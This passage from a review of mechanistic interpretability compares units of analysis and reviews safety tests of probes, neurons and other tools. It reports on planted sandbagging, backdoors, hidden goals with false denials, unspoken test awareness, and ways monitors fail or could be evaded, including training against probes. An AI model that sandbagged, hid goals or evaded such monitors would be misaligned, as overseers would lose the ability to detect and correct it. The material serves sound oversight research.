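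A smaller experiment showed that nonlinear mappings can also make it harder to see where a computation happens. It repeated the original DAS test, in which a network compares two pairs of objects. With rotations, accuracy for the intermediate comparisons fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the comparisons were available mainly in the earlier layers. With nonlinear mappings, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer. But the mappings did not fit every algorithm, since one that copies the first object scored about 50% with every kind of mapping. Sutter and colleagues think a larger mapping would have succeeded.

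Restricting the search to rotations avoids this problem, but the search may then miss a variable that the model stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Testing the same mapping on a randomised model at least shows how much of the success comes from the mapping rather than the model.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even simple units can support many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit.

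XOR itself can be computed in several ways, for example:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

These formulas give the same answers but have different intermediate steps. When both inputs are 1, the bracketed expressions are both 1 in the first formula and both 0 in the second. A mechanistic explanation should therefore show which formula the network uses.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that still computed XOR with all other neurons and connections removed. They found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then assigned a logical operation to each neuron in a circuit and checked that its activations were consistent with that operation. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

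A search in the opposite direction started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. It found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy under swaps, including some for each algorithm. In larger networks with five neurons per hidden layer, the median network had about 910,000 circuit interpretations and 3,700 mappings.

Some of these explanations may differ only slightly, for example by one connection, and perfect accuracy is a weaker requirement than reproducing the network's exact output. Training the network on several logical operations at once also reduced the number of explanations, though only up to four operations. A language model performs far more tasks, which might reduce the number further. But a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones still had many valid circuits, with 3,209 in the last few layers alone.

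Several explanations can be equally simple, so choosing the simplest does not always help. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting an equivalence class, meaning all the explanations that fit the evidence equally well. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, a new kind of intervention may distinguish two circuits that earlier tests could not. Until then, an ablation supports the claim that a circuit affects behaviour on the tested prompts, but not the claim that no other circuit could explain that behaviour.

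### Testing the choice of unit

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. A researcher who runs 1,000 tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, should expect about 50 false positives.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces this with a language model that has random weights. Some of its activations correlated with whether film reviews were positive or negative, and a probe classified the reviews better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes the false correlations but does not fix the problem with the probe. The probe's accuracy, like the SAE scores described earlier, needs to be compared with results from randomised models.

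The paper distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit. Probes and SAEs often leave too much freedom in the choice of explanation, so it helps to restrict the kinds allowed. For ablations and circuits, the problem is redundancy, and more varied interventions can help. To make the choices explicit, the paper scores an explanation e by its average error:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer predicted by e)

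Researchers have to state which questions they ask, which explanations they allow and how they measure the error D. Choosing a unit of analysis is part of deciding which explanations to allow. If even the best explanation in terms of neurons has a large error, neurons are a poor unit for those questions. If several explanations have the same lowest error, researchers cannot choose between them using those questions alone.

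A random control can test the unit too. For example, a researcher could rotate a layer's activations at random and repeat the analysis on the new axes. If the new axes perform as well as the neurons did, the original result is no evidence that neurons are special. Such controls can take little compute, because 20 random versions are enough to bring the smallest possible p-value to 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

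*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* treats the choice of unit as a hypothesis and recommends testing it against larger and smaller units. For example, a researcher who finds a neuron that seems to represent Texas should check whether the information remains elsewhere in the model after the neuron is removed, and one who finds such a direction should check whether a few neurons are enough to carry the information.

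The paper also sets out rules for drawing further conclusions. It separates what a probe can read from what the model uses, and warns that an ablation that changes behaviour does not reveal what the component computes. Nor does a list of components with known roles explain how they depend on each other. A researcher should then check which parts of the explanation stay the same in other models or training runs, and reconsider the unit accordingly. For instance, an SAE's individual features vary with the random seed, but the subspaces they occupy can be reproducible, so a claim about the subspace would be safer than one about a particular feature.

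### Decomposing weights instead of activations

A further option is to divide up the model's weights. Neurons, directions and SAE features describe the activations on a given input, while the weights are the same for every input. Researchers can write a weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each component measures how far the input points along v and writes that amount along u. For example,

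[3 1; 1 3] = 2 × [1 1; 1 1] + 1 × [1 −1; −1 1]

where the semicolons separate rows. On the input (1, 1), the first component outputs (4, 4) and the second outputs (0, 0). Removing the second would therefore change nothing on this input, although it matters on others.

A complete decomposition of the weights has no error term, because its components add up to the original weights. It also describes operations, such as turning a signal for a name into a higher logit for that name. But the decomposition is not unique. For example, [3 1; 1 3] equals both [2 2; 2 2] + [1 -1; -1 1] and [3 1; 0 0] + [0 0; 1 3], so researchers need another criterion to choose between decompositions. Singular value decomposition requires the directions to be perpendicular. Parameter decomposition methods instead train the components so that the model needs as few as possible on each input.

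The results described earlier, from Ahmad, Joshi and Modi and from *Weights Read and Write Features*, are about name completion rather than agreement, so they do not show whether weight components give smaller or more faithful circuits than neurons do.

### Choosing a unit for a purpose

A pragmatist would reply that an explanation does not have to be unique to be useful. Physicists can describe the same motion using forces or energies and make the same predictions. On this view, a unit is good if it helps researchers predict or control the behaviour they care about. If the goal is to change the model's answer from "Austin" to the capital of another state, the Texas neurons are enough, even if a transcoder would divide the computation differently.

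Arad and colleagues conclude that there was no clear winner in the competition based on *MIB*. The results show that the best method can depend on the purpose. A method that filtered out connections with inconsistent effects came closest to the full model's behaviour, including the parts that worked against the right answer. Combining several attribution methods was better for finding components that improve performance.

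Researchers need controls whatever purpose they choose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that different purposes call for different explanations, but points out that a method can also do well on a practical benchmark by chance. Once researchers have fixed the questions, the allowed explanations and the measure of error, there is a fact about which explanation does best.

Joshi and colleagues also ask whether success carries over to new situations. A steering direction may work on every prompt in a test set and fail on others, because the test prompts did not separate the concept from something that usually accompanies it. A researcher who only wants to change answers on similar prompts may accept that risk, but claiming that a model has no other way to produce an answer requires ruling out the alternatives, which neither Dallas analysis does.

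## How each unit has performed in safety tests

Safety researchers use internal units to detect lies and harmful requests, to change a model's behaviour, and to find out what someone has trained a model to hide. The usual alternative is a black-box method, which relies only on the model's output, such as having a second language model check a transcript for signs of misconduct.

In most tests, researchers instruct or train a model to misbehave, so they know the right answer. But this planted misbehaviour may be easier to find than misbehaviour that arises on its own.

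### Probes trained on simple statements

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect the intention to deceive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell the model to pretend to be an honest person, and insert a factual statement as its reply, such as one that begins "The blue whale is the".
2. Insert the same statement after telling the model to pretend to be a deceptive person.
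3. Train a logistic regression to tell the two cases apart from the residual stream. Leave out the last five tokens of the reply, so that the probe cannot rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

The original probe had an AUROC above 0.96, where 0.5 is chance, on scenarios such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on a test (sandbagging).

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets of the model's own responses. The average AUROC was only 0.689. It was 0.984 for a game in which the prompt explicitly told the model to lie, but 0.518 for sandbagging. On questions where the model knew the facts but the prompt pressured it to misstate them, the AUROC was 0.374, so the probe tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

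Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings to find out what most affected performance. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation. The choice of layer explained 2.7%, though they compared only three layers. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the score on the pressured answers from 0.374 to 0.697. The average score was 0.797 with the best instructions for each dataset, but they picked those instructions after seeing the results. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, averaged 0.721.

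Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive responses of almost every type, but a direction learned from one type often fails on another. Some of the near-perfect probes may have learned accidental differences between a dataset's honest and deceptive examples. Probes trained with the original recipe had a similar problem in earlier tests, where they often flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive.

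*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tried deception probes on models with planted sandbagging. In one model, Cedar, the probe's scores were clearly elevated across many evaluations, except in tic-tac-toe, where they tended to be higher when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered on purpose. Another model, Oak, stops sandbagging when given a password, but its scores were no higher without the password than with it. The auditors detected this failure by telling the models to sandbag by different amounts. Oak's scores did not rise with the amount, so the auditors disregarded them.

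### Monitoring agents

According to *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), comparisons between probes and black-box monitors have had mixed results. For example, probes did at least as well as black-box monitors at detecting strategic lies in response to unsafe requests, but white-box methods, which use a model's internals, did not help an AI agent audit models for misalignment.

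Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether more varied training data would help. They collected 163,016 transcripts in 28 categories. Half of the transcripts end in a reply that contradicts something the model should know, usually from earlier in the conversation. They trained four kinds of probe on activations from six layers. The simplest averages the scores of separate linear probes at different layers. The most flexible, the axial probe, is a small transformer that combines information across layers and tokens, so it does not correspond to any single direction.

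To monitor an agent, they insert a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and compare the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". If the agent has been working on something the user did not ask for, "No" is a lie and should get the higher falsehood score. Subtracting one score from the other removes any bias caused by the rest of the transcript.

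The agents had an ordinary task, and in some runs the researchers also told them to carry out a secret side task. The table compares these results with results from two tests of other lies. The researchers did not plant the behaviour in the last row.

| Test | Source of the behaviour | Probe AUROC | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret tasks in SHADE-Arena | Researchers' instructions | 0.987 | 0.977 for the best text monitor |
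| Secret tasks in BashArena | Researchers' instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 for the best text monitor |
| Denials of hidden goals | Researchers' finetuning | 0.908 (median) | 0.913 for the model's own output probabilities |
| Political falsehoods | Developers' ordinary training | At least 0.98, except in the smallest model | A text judge supplied the labels |

The probes' advantage over text monitors was larger when false alarms had to be rare. The best probe on Qwen3.5-397B and a monitor based on the open model Kimi K3 were each set to flag 1% of innocent steps. Of the steps after an agent began its secret task, the probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more than the monitor. The probes were also far cheaper to run.

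The text monitors could not read the agents' private reasoning, where a plan to misbehave may be obvious. Hollinsworth and colleagues withheld it because future models' reasoning may reveal less. They also tried monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the providers' systems blocked too many requests for a fair comparison.

Even a 1% false alarm rate per step can be too high for long tasks. If an innocent agent takes 50 steps and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms may be a challenge in real deployments.

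For most of the larger models, the four kinds of probe had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other, so averaged linear probes did nearly as well as the axial probe. The exception was Kimi K3, where the averaged linear probes scored 0.89 and the axial probe scored 0.98.

### Lies that the words do not reveal

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B that researchers had finetuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. If two of these models deny having a particular goal and only one has it, a monitor with access only to the denials cannot tell which model is lying.

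The axial probe distinguished false denials from true ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 in five of the eight models. Seven of the models came from an earlier study by Cooney and colleagues, who had found probes ineffective at this task. Besides the training data, the probe's design and the follow-up question may also explain some of the improvement.

But a simpler measure did equally well. The researchers asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and calculated

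self-report = log p(No) − log p(Yes)

from the probabilities the model gave to each answer. Suppose two models both answer "Yes", but one gives "No" a probability of 2% and the other 0.01%. Their scores are about −3.9 and −9.2, so the first is more likely to have lied. This measure requires access to output probabilities but not to any internal unit.

The probe did worst, with an AUROC of 0.63, on a model with a planted tendency to sandbag at maths. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the researchers included an example of the sandbagging in the conversation. They suggest that the model may not have represented itself as having the hidden goal until it saw the example.

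Another model recommended a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, but only to enterprise customers. The probe detected false denials almost perfectly (0.997) when the prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer, but caught only 2% of them when the user was identified as a free customer. Hollinsworth and colleagues interpret this as a difference between personas, because the model behaves normally with free customers and may not represent the goal as its own. A probe may therefore miss a hidden goal if the auditor never elicits the persona that has it.

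The political test used 90 questions on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. The probes worked well, but a Claude model had labeled the answers by reading them, so a text monitor without the same censorship could also detect the falsehoods. The probes therefore have an advantage only for someone whose models all share the censorship. The researchers also kept only answers that the Claude model rated as clearly false or clearly truthful, which makes the task easier.

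### Harmful requests in a deployed system

Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes their development on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These probes detect misbehaviour by the user, so researchers do not have to plant misbehaviour in the model to test them. False alarms are a serious problem, however, because harmful requests can look very similar to ordinary questions about defending computers.

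The probes had particular difficulty with long prompts. A basic linear probe averages its score over all n tokens:

score = (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · xₙ) / n

If ten tokens in a 10,000-token prompt score 5 and the others score 0, the average is only 0.005. Kramár and colleagues tried replacing the average with a maximum, which would be 5 in this example. Their MultiMax probe first passes each activation through a small network to get y, then adds up the highest score from each of several learned vectors v:

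score = maxⱼ(v₁ · yⱼ) + maxⱼ(v₂ · yⱼ) + …

Another version averages over every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. With changes like these, probes trained only on shorter prompts worked better on long ones.

The advantage of probes here was mostly cost. The best probes were about as accurate as classifiers made by prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining the two methods gave the best results, with the probe's classification used when its score was very high or very low and Gemini 2.5 Flash's used otherwise. One version sent only 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower error rate than either method alone, though the estimates were imprecise.

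Neither approach reliably stops determined attackers, and the new methods did not greatly reduce the success rate of attacks that adapt to the monitor. The evaluation in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) is also limited, because its labels come from a language model that judges the text, and it leaves out passages that the judge did not label. High accuracy therefore means that the probe agrees with the judge, and cannot show that the probe detects misuse the judge misses.

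### Detection without labelled examples

A probe needs labelled examples of the behaviour, which may not exist for a new kind of harm. Researchers can choose SAE features and neurons by their descriptions instead. In earlier comparisons, methods trained on labels often outperformed sparse dictionaries.

Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activated them most strongly, their automated descriptions, and the words they promoted according to the J-lens. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than two simple black-box methods, keyword search and similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are therefore most useful as a first detector, before researchers have collected enough examples to train a probe.

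### Steering

Shone and Dunlap also steered models with the fixed vectors that neurons add to the residual stream. This changed the models' behaviour about as well as trained steering methods did. That is a good result for units that need no extra training, but it does not show that neurons work better than the simplest black-box method, writing an instruction in the prompt.

A direction that detects a behaviour may not be useful for changing it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. The backdoors had been planted in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along a direction derived from six questions that Anthropic had used to build a probe for detecting such models worked no better than steering along random directions. No single change switched off the backdoors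 across a whole family of models without damaging them.

A direction derived from the trigger worked better, but a user worried about a backdoor would not know the trigger. This result fits the earlier distinction between reading and writing vectors. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so a steering method may look safer than it is if researchers use only those tests.

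### Auditing finetuned models

An auditor does not know in advance what behaviour to look for, so a probe for one behaviour is of limited help. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the neurons of finetuned models with the same neurons in the original models. A Chinese news report on their work, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), describes a test with 68 sets of small changes to a model's weights. Fifty-eight sets produced a hidden behaviour, such as stating false facts or exploiting flaws in a reward, and ten were clean controls. Most of the sets came from public sources, but people had deliberately planted all 58 hidden behaviours.

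Claude Opus 5.5 audited the models without any information about how they had been trained. It examined each of the 58 models three times with each set of tools, for 174 audits per set.

| Tools available to the auditor | Hidden behaviour correctly identified |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the direction that finetuning changed most | 61% |
| Outputs and steering, plus descriptions of neurons | 75% |

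Both kinds of unit helped the auditor do better than it did with outputs alone. The direction added 21 percentage points and the neurons another 14. The order in which they were added may affect these figures, because the neurons might have provided some of the same information without the direction. The percentages exclude the ten clean models, so they do not show how often the auditor would wrongly flag a clean one.

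One model had learned to talk about Israeli food only when the date was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. The auditor still identified it in all three attempts when given the neuron descriptions. Finetuning seems to reuse neurons that already had a role in the original model. This helps explain why a change in their activity can reveal a behaviour before it appears in the outputs.

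Having an earlier version of the model to compare gives auditors more to work with than they would otherwise have. Claude Opus 5.5 also served as the judge, although it scored the answers against descriptions of the training. Hollinsworth and colleagues mention an attempt to help an auditing agent that failed, unlike this one, so success may depend on the tools and on how the agent uses them.

### Knowledge that unlearning hides

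Unlearning is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 publicly available models that had undergone unlearning for cybersecurity. On multiple-choice questions, some scored close to 25%, the rate for random guessing among four options.

The researchers then ignored the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of each answer. 凤凰网 reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning. For example, a model might choose the wrong letter but still give the correct answer's text a probability four times higher than any other option's. Most of the methods tested therefore seem to hide knowledge instead of removing it.

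Output probabilities alone were enough to reveal that the models were hiding knowledge, so the neurons were no better than a black-box test at detecting the problem. They did help explain how the models hid the knowledge. In some models, text about cybersecurity seemed to disrupt the computation. Others seemed to compute the answer and then suppress it near the output. The hiding was an unintended side effect of training with a different goal.

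### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would in real use. A person or another model can detect this recognition if the model mentions the test in its written reasoning, but some models may recognise a test without mentioning it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites such unspoken thinking as a reason Anthropic's team now puts more effort into monitoring activations. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

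Anthropic has used SAE features to study test awareness. Der, Kamath and Thompson describe the usual approach, in which researchers find transcripts with worrying behaviour, identify the important active features, and use them as probes on other transcripts. A transcript can activate many features, so for Claude Opus 4.6's system card (the report published with the model), Anthropic's researchers compared contrasting prompts to isolate the relevant groups of features.

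The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release also used a method that describes a whole activation vector in words instead of dividing it into features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work together. The first copy turns an activation h into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description:

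h → description → ĥ

Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. In the audit, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers had not planted this awareness, and a monitor reading Claude's words would not have found a direct statement of it.

The descriptions can still be wrong, because training does not directly reward accuracy. A description could include a false detail and still allow the second copy to rebuild the activation well, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods. Even a correct description shows only that the model represented the situation as a test, not that this changed its behaviour.

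Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also asked AI agents to investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, so the right answer was known. The agents with access to the written descriptions outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without seeing the data used to misalign the model.

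## What a safety claim needs from its unit

Suppose a linear probe for deception does well on a set of test transcripts. A developer might conclude that the model represents deception, that the probe will catch deception in deployment, that removing the probe's direction will make the model honest, or that a model with low scores cannot deceive anyone. The test supports the first conclusion much better than the last.

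### Four claims

Let X stand for a behaviour, such as deliberately failing a test.

| Claim | Meaning | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Representation: the model represents X | Activations separate cases with X from cases without it | The separation is no better than in a fair control |
| Detection: this monitor detects X | It raises an alarm in most cases with X and in few others | Many missed cases or false alarms in real use |
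| Control: changing this unit controls X | Editing the unit switches X on or off, or changes its strength | X continues as before after the edit |
| Absence: the model has no mechanism for X | No unit or combination of units would produce X in any situation | One genuine example of X |

One suitable unit is enough to show that a model represents a concept, or that the concept can be detected or controlled. A claim that the concept is absent covers every unit and every combination of units, so a search that finds nothing is only as convincing as the method's ability to find the concept when it is present. Nanda (2025) draws the same contrast in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, arguing that interpretability may be able to show that a model is misaligned, but that failing to show this is little evidence that the model is aligned.

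A unit that supports one claim may not support another. For example, Harabor and colleagues could not switch off backdoors using a direction based on a probe that detects them. Similarly, ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that may never have stored it.

### How often an alarm is right

Take a monitor that detects 99% of cases of X and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. If X occurs in one case out of 10,000, then 1,000,000 cases include 100 with X and 999,900 without it. The monitor raises

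100 × 0.99 = 99 correct alarms

999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false alarms

so the share of alarms that are correct is 99 / (99 + 9,999), or about 1%.

Perfect detection would hardly change this, because 100 / (100 + 9,999) is also about 1%. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise the share to about 50%. Adding a second monitor with the original error rates to check only the flagged cases would have the same effect, since it would confirm about 98 of the correct alarms and 100 of the false ones. But a second monitor helps this much only if its errors are independent of the first one's. If both flag role-play as deception, the second will confirm the first one's false alarms.

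When the monitor doesn't flag a case, the chance that the case involves X falls to about one in 990,000. This figure depends on the monitor running and on its 99% detection rate holding for the kinds of X that occur in use. If the rate drops to 50% on an unfamiliar kind, the monitor misses 50 cases per million instead of one. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a blog commentary on the company's report of that name, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap it had previously overlooked.

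### How likely a search is to find everything

Suppose a model has ten mechanisms for X, and a researcher has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so there is a 65% chance of missing at least one. To be 95% sure of finding them all, the researcher would need about a 99.5% chance of finding each.

A missed mechanism matters most if it can produce X without the others. If all ten mechanisms have to work together to produce X, disabling any one of them stops it.

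The searches may also not be independent. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance of finding all ten mechanisms rises to 90%, but in the other 10% of cases the researcher finds none. An SAE that lacks every relevant feature could make all the searches fail together. The researcher also doesn't know that there are ten mechanisms, so after finding nine, they cannot tell that one is left.

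A model may have no separate mechanism for deception. If it is good at planning and at predicting people, it could deceive them by combining general skills, none of which looks deceptive by itself. Every unit could then have an accurate, harmless label, and the claim that deception is absent would still be false.

### Which premises each claim needs

Five premises can connect a finding about a unit to a safety claim, but only absence requires all five.

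| Premise | Representation | Detection | Control | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unit is not an artefact of the method | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Its label holds across its whole range of activity | Only in the range claimed | Yes, wherever it can affect an alarm | To predict side effects | Yes, for every unit |
| Interventions show that it matters in normal operation | No | No | The edit must work, but the model need not normally use the unit | Yes |
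| Nothing else can do its job | No | To guarantee that X cannot bypass the monitor | To switch X off reliably | Yes |
| The finding persists in new conditions | No, if the claim covers only the cases tested | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Detection requires little understanding of the mechanism because a monitor can rely on a side effect, as a smoke alarm relies on smoke to detect fire. A deception probe can be useful even if the model never uses the probe's direction, as long as activity along that direction continues to accompany deception.

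### The unit is not an artefact

Dictionary features vary with the random seed and can look interpretable even in a network with random weights, so success with one dictionary does not show that its features are the model's own parts.

Defenders of dictionary features can reply more narrowly that if an edit based on a feature has the predicted effect on the original model, the effect is real regardless of which dictionary the feature came from. This is a good reply when the safety claim is about controlling the model's behavior, but it does not support a claim that the model lacks a concept, because a dictionary can omit a concept without any edit revealing the omission.

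Heads and neurons satisfy this premise best, because they exist before anyone applies an interpretability method, while dictionary features and flexible nonlinear mappings satisfy it worst. But a neuron may still be a poor unit for explaining a particular behaviour, and even a network with random weights has neurons.

### The label holds across the whole range

Researchers often label a unit from the passages that activate it most strongly. The label may be wrong for weaker activations, whose effects can add up across units. If 200 neurons each add 0.02 to a logit difference, together they add 4, although no single one looks important.

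Tigges and colleagues found that, on average over ordinary text, strong activations account for most of neurons' causal effect. A rare harmful behaviour could still depend on weaker activations.

Transcoder features do comparatively well here. Shabalin and Piotrowski found their activating passages easier to tell apart than those of neurons when they included the whole range of activations. But even a feature whose label describes its activations well can fail to activate when it should, because of absorption. This is a problem for claims of detection and a bigger problem for claims of absence. Whole layers and most heads do worst, because they perform several functions and no short label covers them all.

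### The unit matters in normal operation

An intervention can exaggerate a unit's importance by disturbing everything that depends on it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* gives an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song, but permanently damaging the same region disrupts it only temporarily. The sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, so it does not isolate the region's own contribution. Ablation in a language model resembles the sudden silencing because the weights have no chance to adapt.

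Better experiments can reduce this problem. The paper recommends stating what operation a unit is supposed to perform, then predicting where and when an intervention on it should have an effect and what it should leave unchanged. For example, if a neuron represents that the user is a child, changing it should affect the model's word choice but not its arithmetic. Researchers can also use activations from matched prompts and controls of the same size.

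Attention heads, neurons and subspaces of the residual stream are the best candidates for a safety claim's unit, because researchers can set them to values that occur naturally on other prompts. Directions inside an MLP are riskier, since swapping activations along them can turn on a normally dormant pathway. Steering a dictionary feature far beyond its usual strength gives only weak evidence about what it normally does.

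### Nothing else can do its job

Testing for a substitute requires removing several units together. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* describes an experiment on mice that were preparing to move. When researchers briefly silenced a motor region on one side of the brain, its activity pattern changed but soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not recover before the waiting period ended. Each side could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

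Those researchers had an obvious second region to test. Researchers studying a language model have no such guide to its backups, and there are far too many possible combinations of units to search. Methods such as conditional co-ablation can remove a known set of units and rank the likely backups, but they cannot prove that no others exist.

Another approach is to choose a unit that nothing can bypass, such as the residual stream at every token position after a given layer. If a researcher could remove X from it completely, along with everything from which later layers could work X out, no later component could restore X. Removing that much information would probably damage many other abilities. The full residual stream is the hardest unit to bypass and single neurons or features are the easiest, but the residual stream is too large a unit to explain how the model produces X.

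### The finding persists

Developers cannot test every prompt, and further training may change what a unit does. Training can also make tests misleading. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that when companies report results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Training against an internal monitor could cause the same problem, because a model might learn to avoid activating the monitored direction while continuing the behaviour it was meant to detect.

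As a precaution, researchers can repeat the measurements after each round of training. They can also intervene on a model's awareness of being tested. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Nanda discussed Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where simple steering did better than more complex methods. Such steering still depends on the previous premises, because if it suppresses only one sign of suspicion, the model may still act as if it were being tested.

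No kind of unit clearly meets this premise. Neurons are the easiest to follow through further training, because each keeps its place in the network, so an auditor can compare its activity before and after. Narrow probes and old dictionaries do worst, since developers may have to refit them. For new prompts, the choice of training examples can matter more than the choice of unit, as Natarajan and colleagues found with deception probes.

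### One layer of defence

Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, once believed that interpretability was a realistic way to make safeguards highly reliable, and perhaps the only one. Nanda reasoned that a deceptive model can write whatever its overseers want to read, but that faking its internal computations seems much harder. Nanda still considers this plausible but now thinks that interpretability has equally serious problems. Its tools make errors, researchers have no complete correct answer to check them against, and models contain a "long tail" of odd rules and special cases. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools cannot read them.

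Nanda therefore expects neither interpretability nor black-box methods to make safeguards for superintelligence highly reliable, tentatively defined as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Nanda recommends combining imperfect methods. A probe that takes little compute could screen every conversation, and an alarm could trigger a check that takes more, such as a language model that reads the written reasoning. Even a less accurate probe helps if its mistakes differ from those of the other checks, as in the example with two monitors.

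This position asks interpretability for useful detection, which the tests in the previous section partly support. It gives up on proving absence.

### Doubts about the mechanistic programme

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability is probably better done without it. The evidence is more mixed. Output probabilities did as well as probes at exposing denials of hidden goals, but Claude Opus 5.5 identified more hidden behaviours when it had information about directions and neurons in addition to outputs.

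Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object mainly to the choice of unit. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argued that complex systems rarely reduce to a small set of simple mechanisms, and that years of work had produced little practical benefit. They favoured a top-down approach that studies representations spread across many neurons. Directions can support detection and control without a full account of neurons and circuits, but they don't solve the problem of showing that something is absent from a model.

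*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* responds to the criticism that the field has produced few innovations. Its examples include the discovery of induction heads, which led to better designs for state space models, a family of alternatives to transformers. These examples show that interpretability can improve AI systems, but they aren't evidence that it can make them safe.

### The case for understanding everything

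Defenders of full reverse engineering answer the problem of absence by proposing to leave out the parts of a model that researchers don't understand. In the discussion of Nanda's essay, one commenter suggests that researchers who understand 99.9% of a model could run only that part, so they wouldn't have to prove that the remaining 0.1% is free of deception. Another proposes building a new model from the understood parts.

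Both proposals replace an absence claim about the original model with a claim about a new one, whose parts researchers supposedly understand. Three objections came up in the same discussion. First, existing explanations covered perhaps 20–50% of the small parts of a model they were meant to explain. Second, a reconstruction from SAE features could carry over unwanted behaviour in the features' exact strengths, even if each label seems right. Third, combining many individually sensible rules could produce something unexpected.

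The replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues tested matched the original's top prediction on only half of a fairly hard set of prompts, far below 99.9%. On the other hand, Nanda allowed that large numbers of AI researchers could change the outlook unpredictably. AI agents already describe neurons and audit models, which brings full reverse engineering closer than it was in 2025, but their work would also need checking for mistakes.

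A safety claim might need only a measure of deception, which is a much easier goal than listing every mechanism. Another commenter argues that a nearly aligned model will tend either to help its developers align its successor or to deceive them about its goals. If so, interpretability would only have to show whether deception is low and falling or high and rising. But a falling measure could also mean that the model has become better at hiding its deception.

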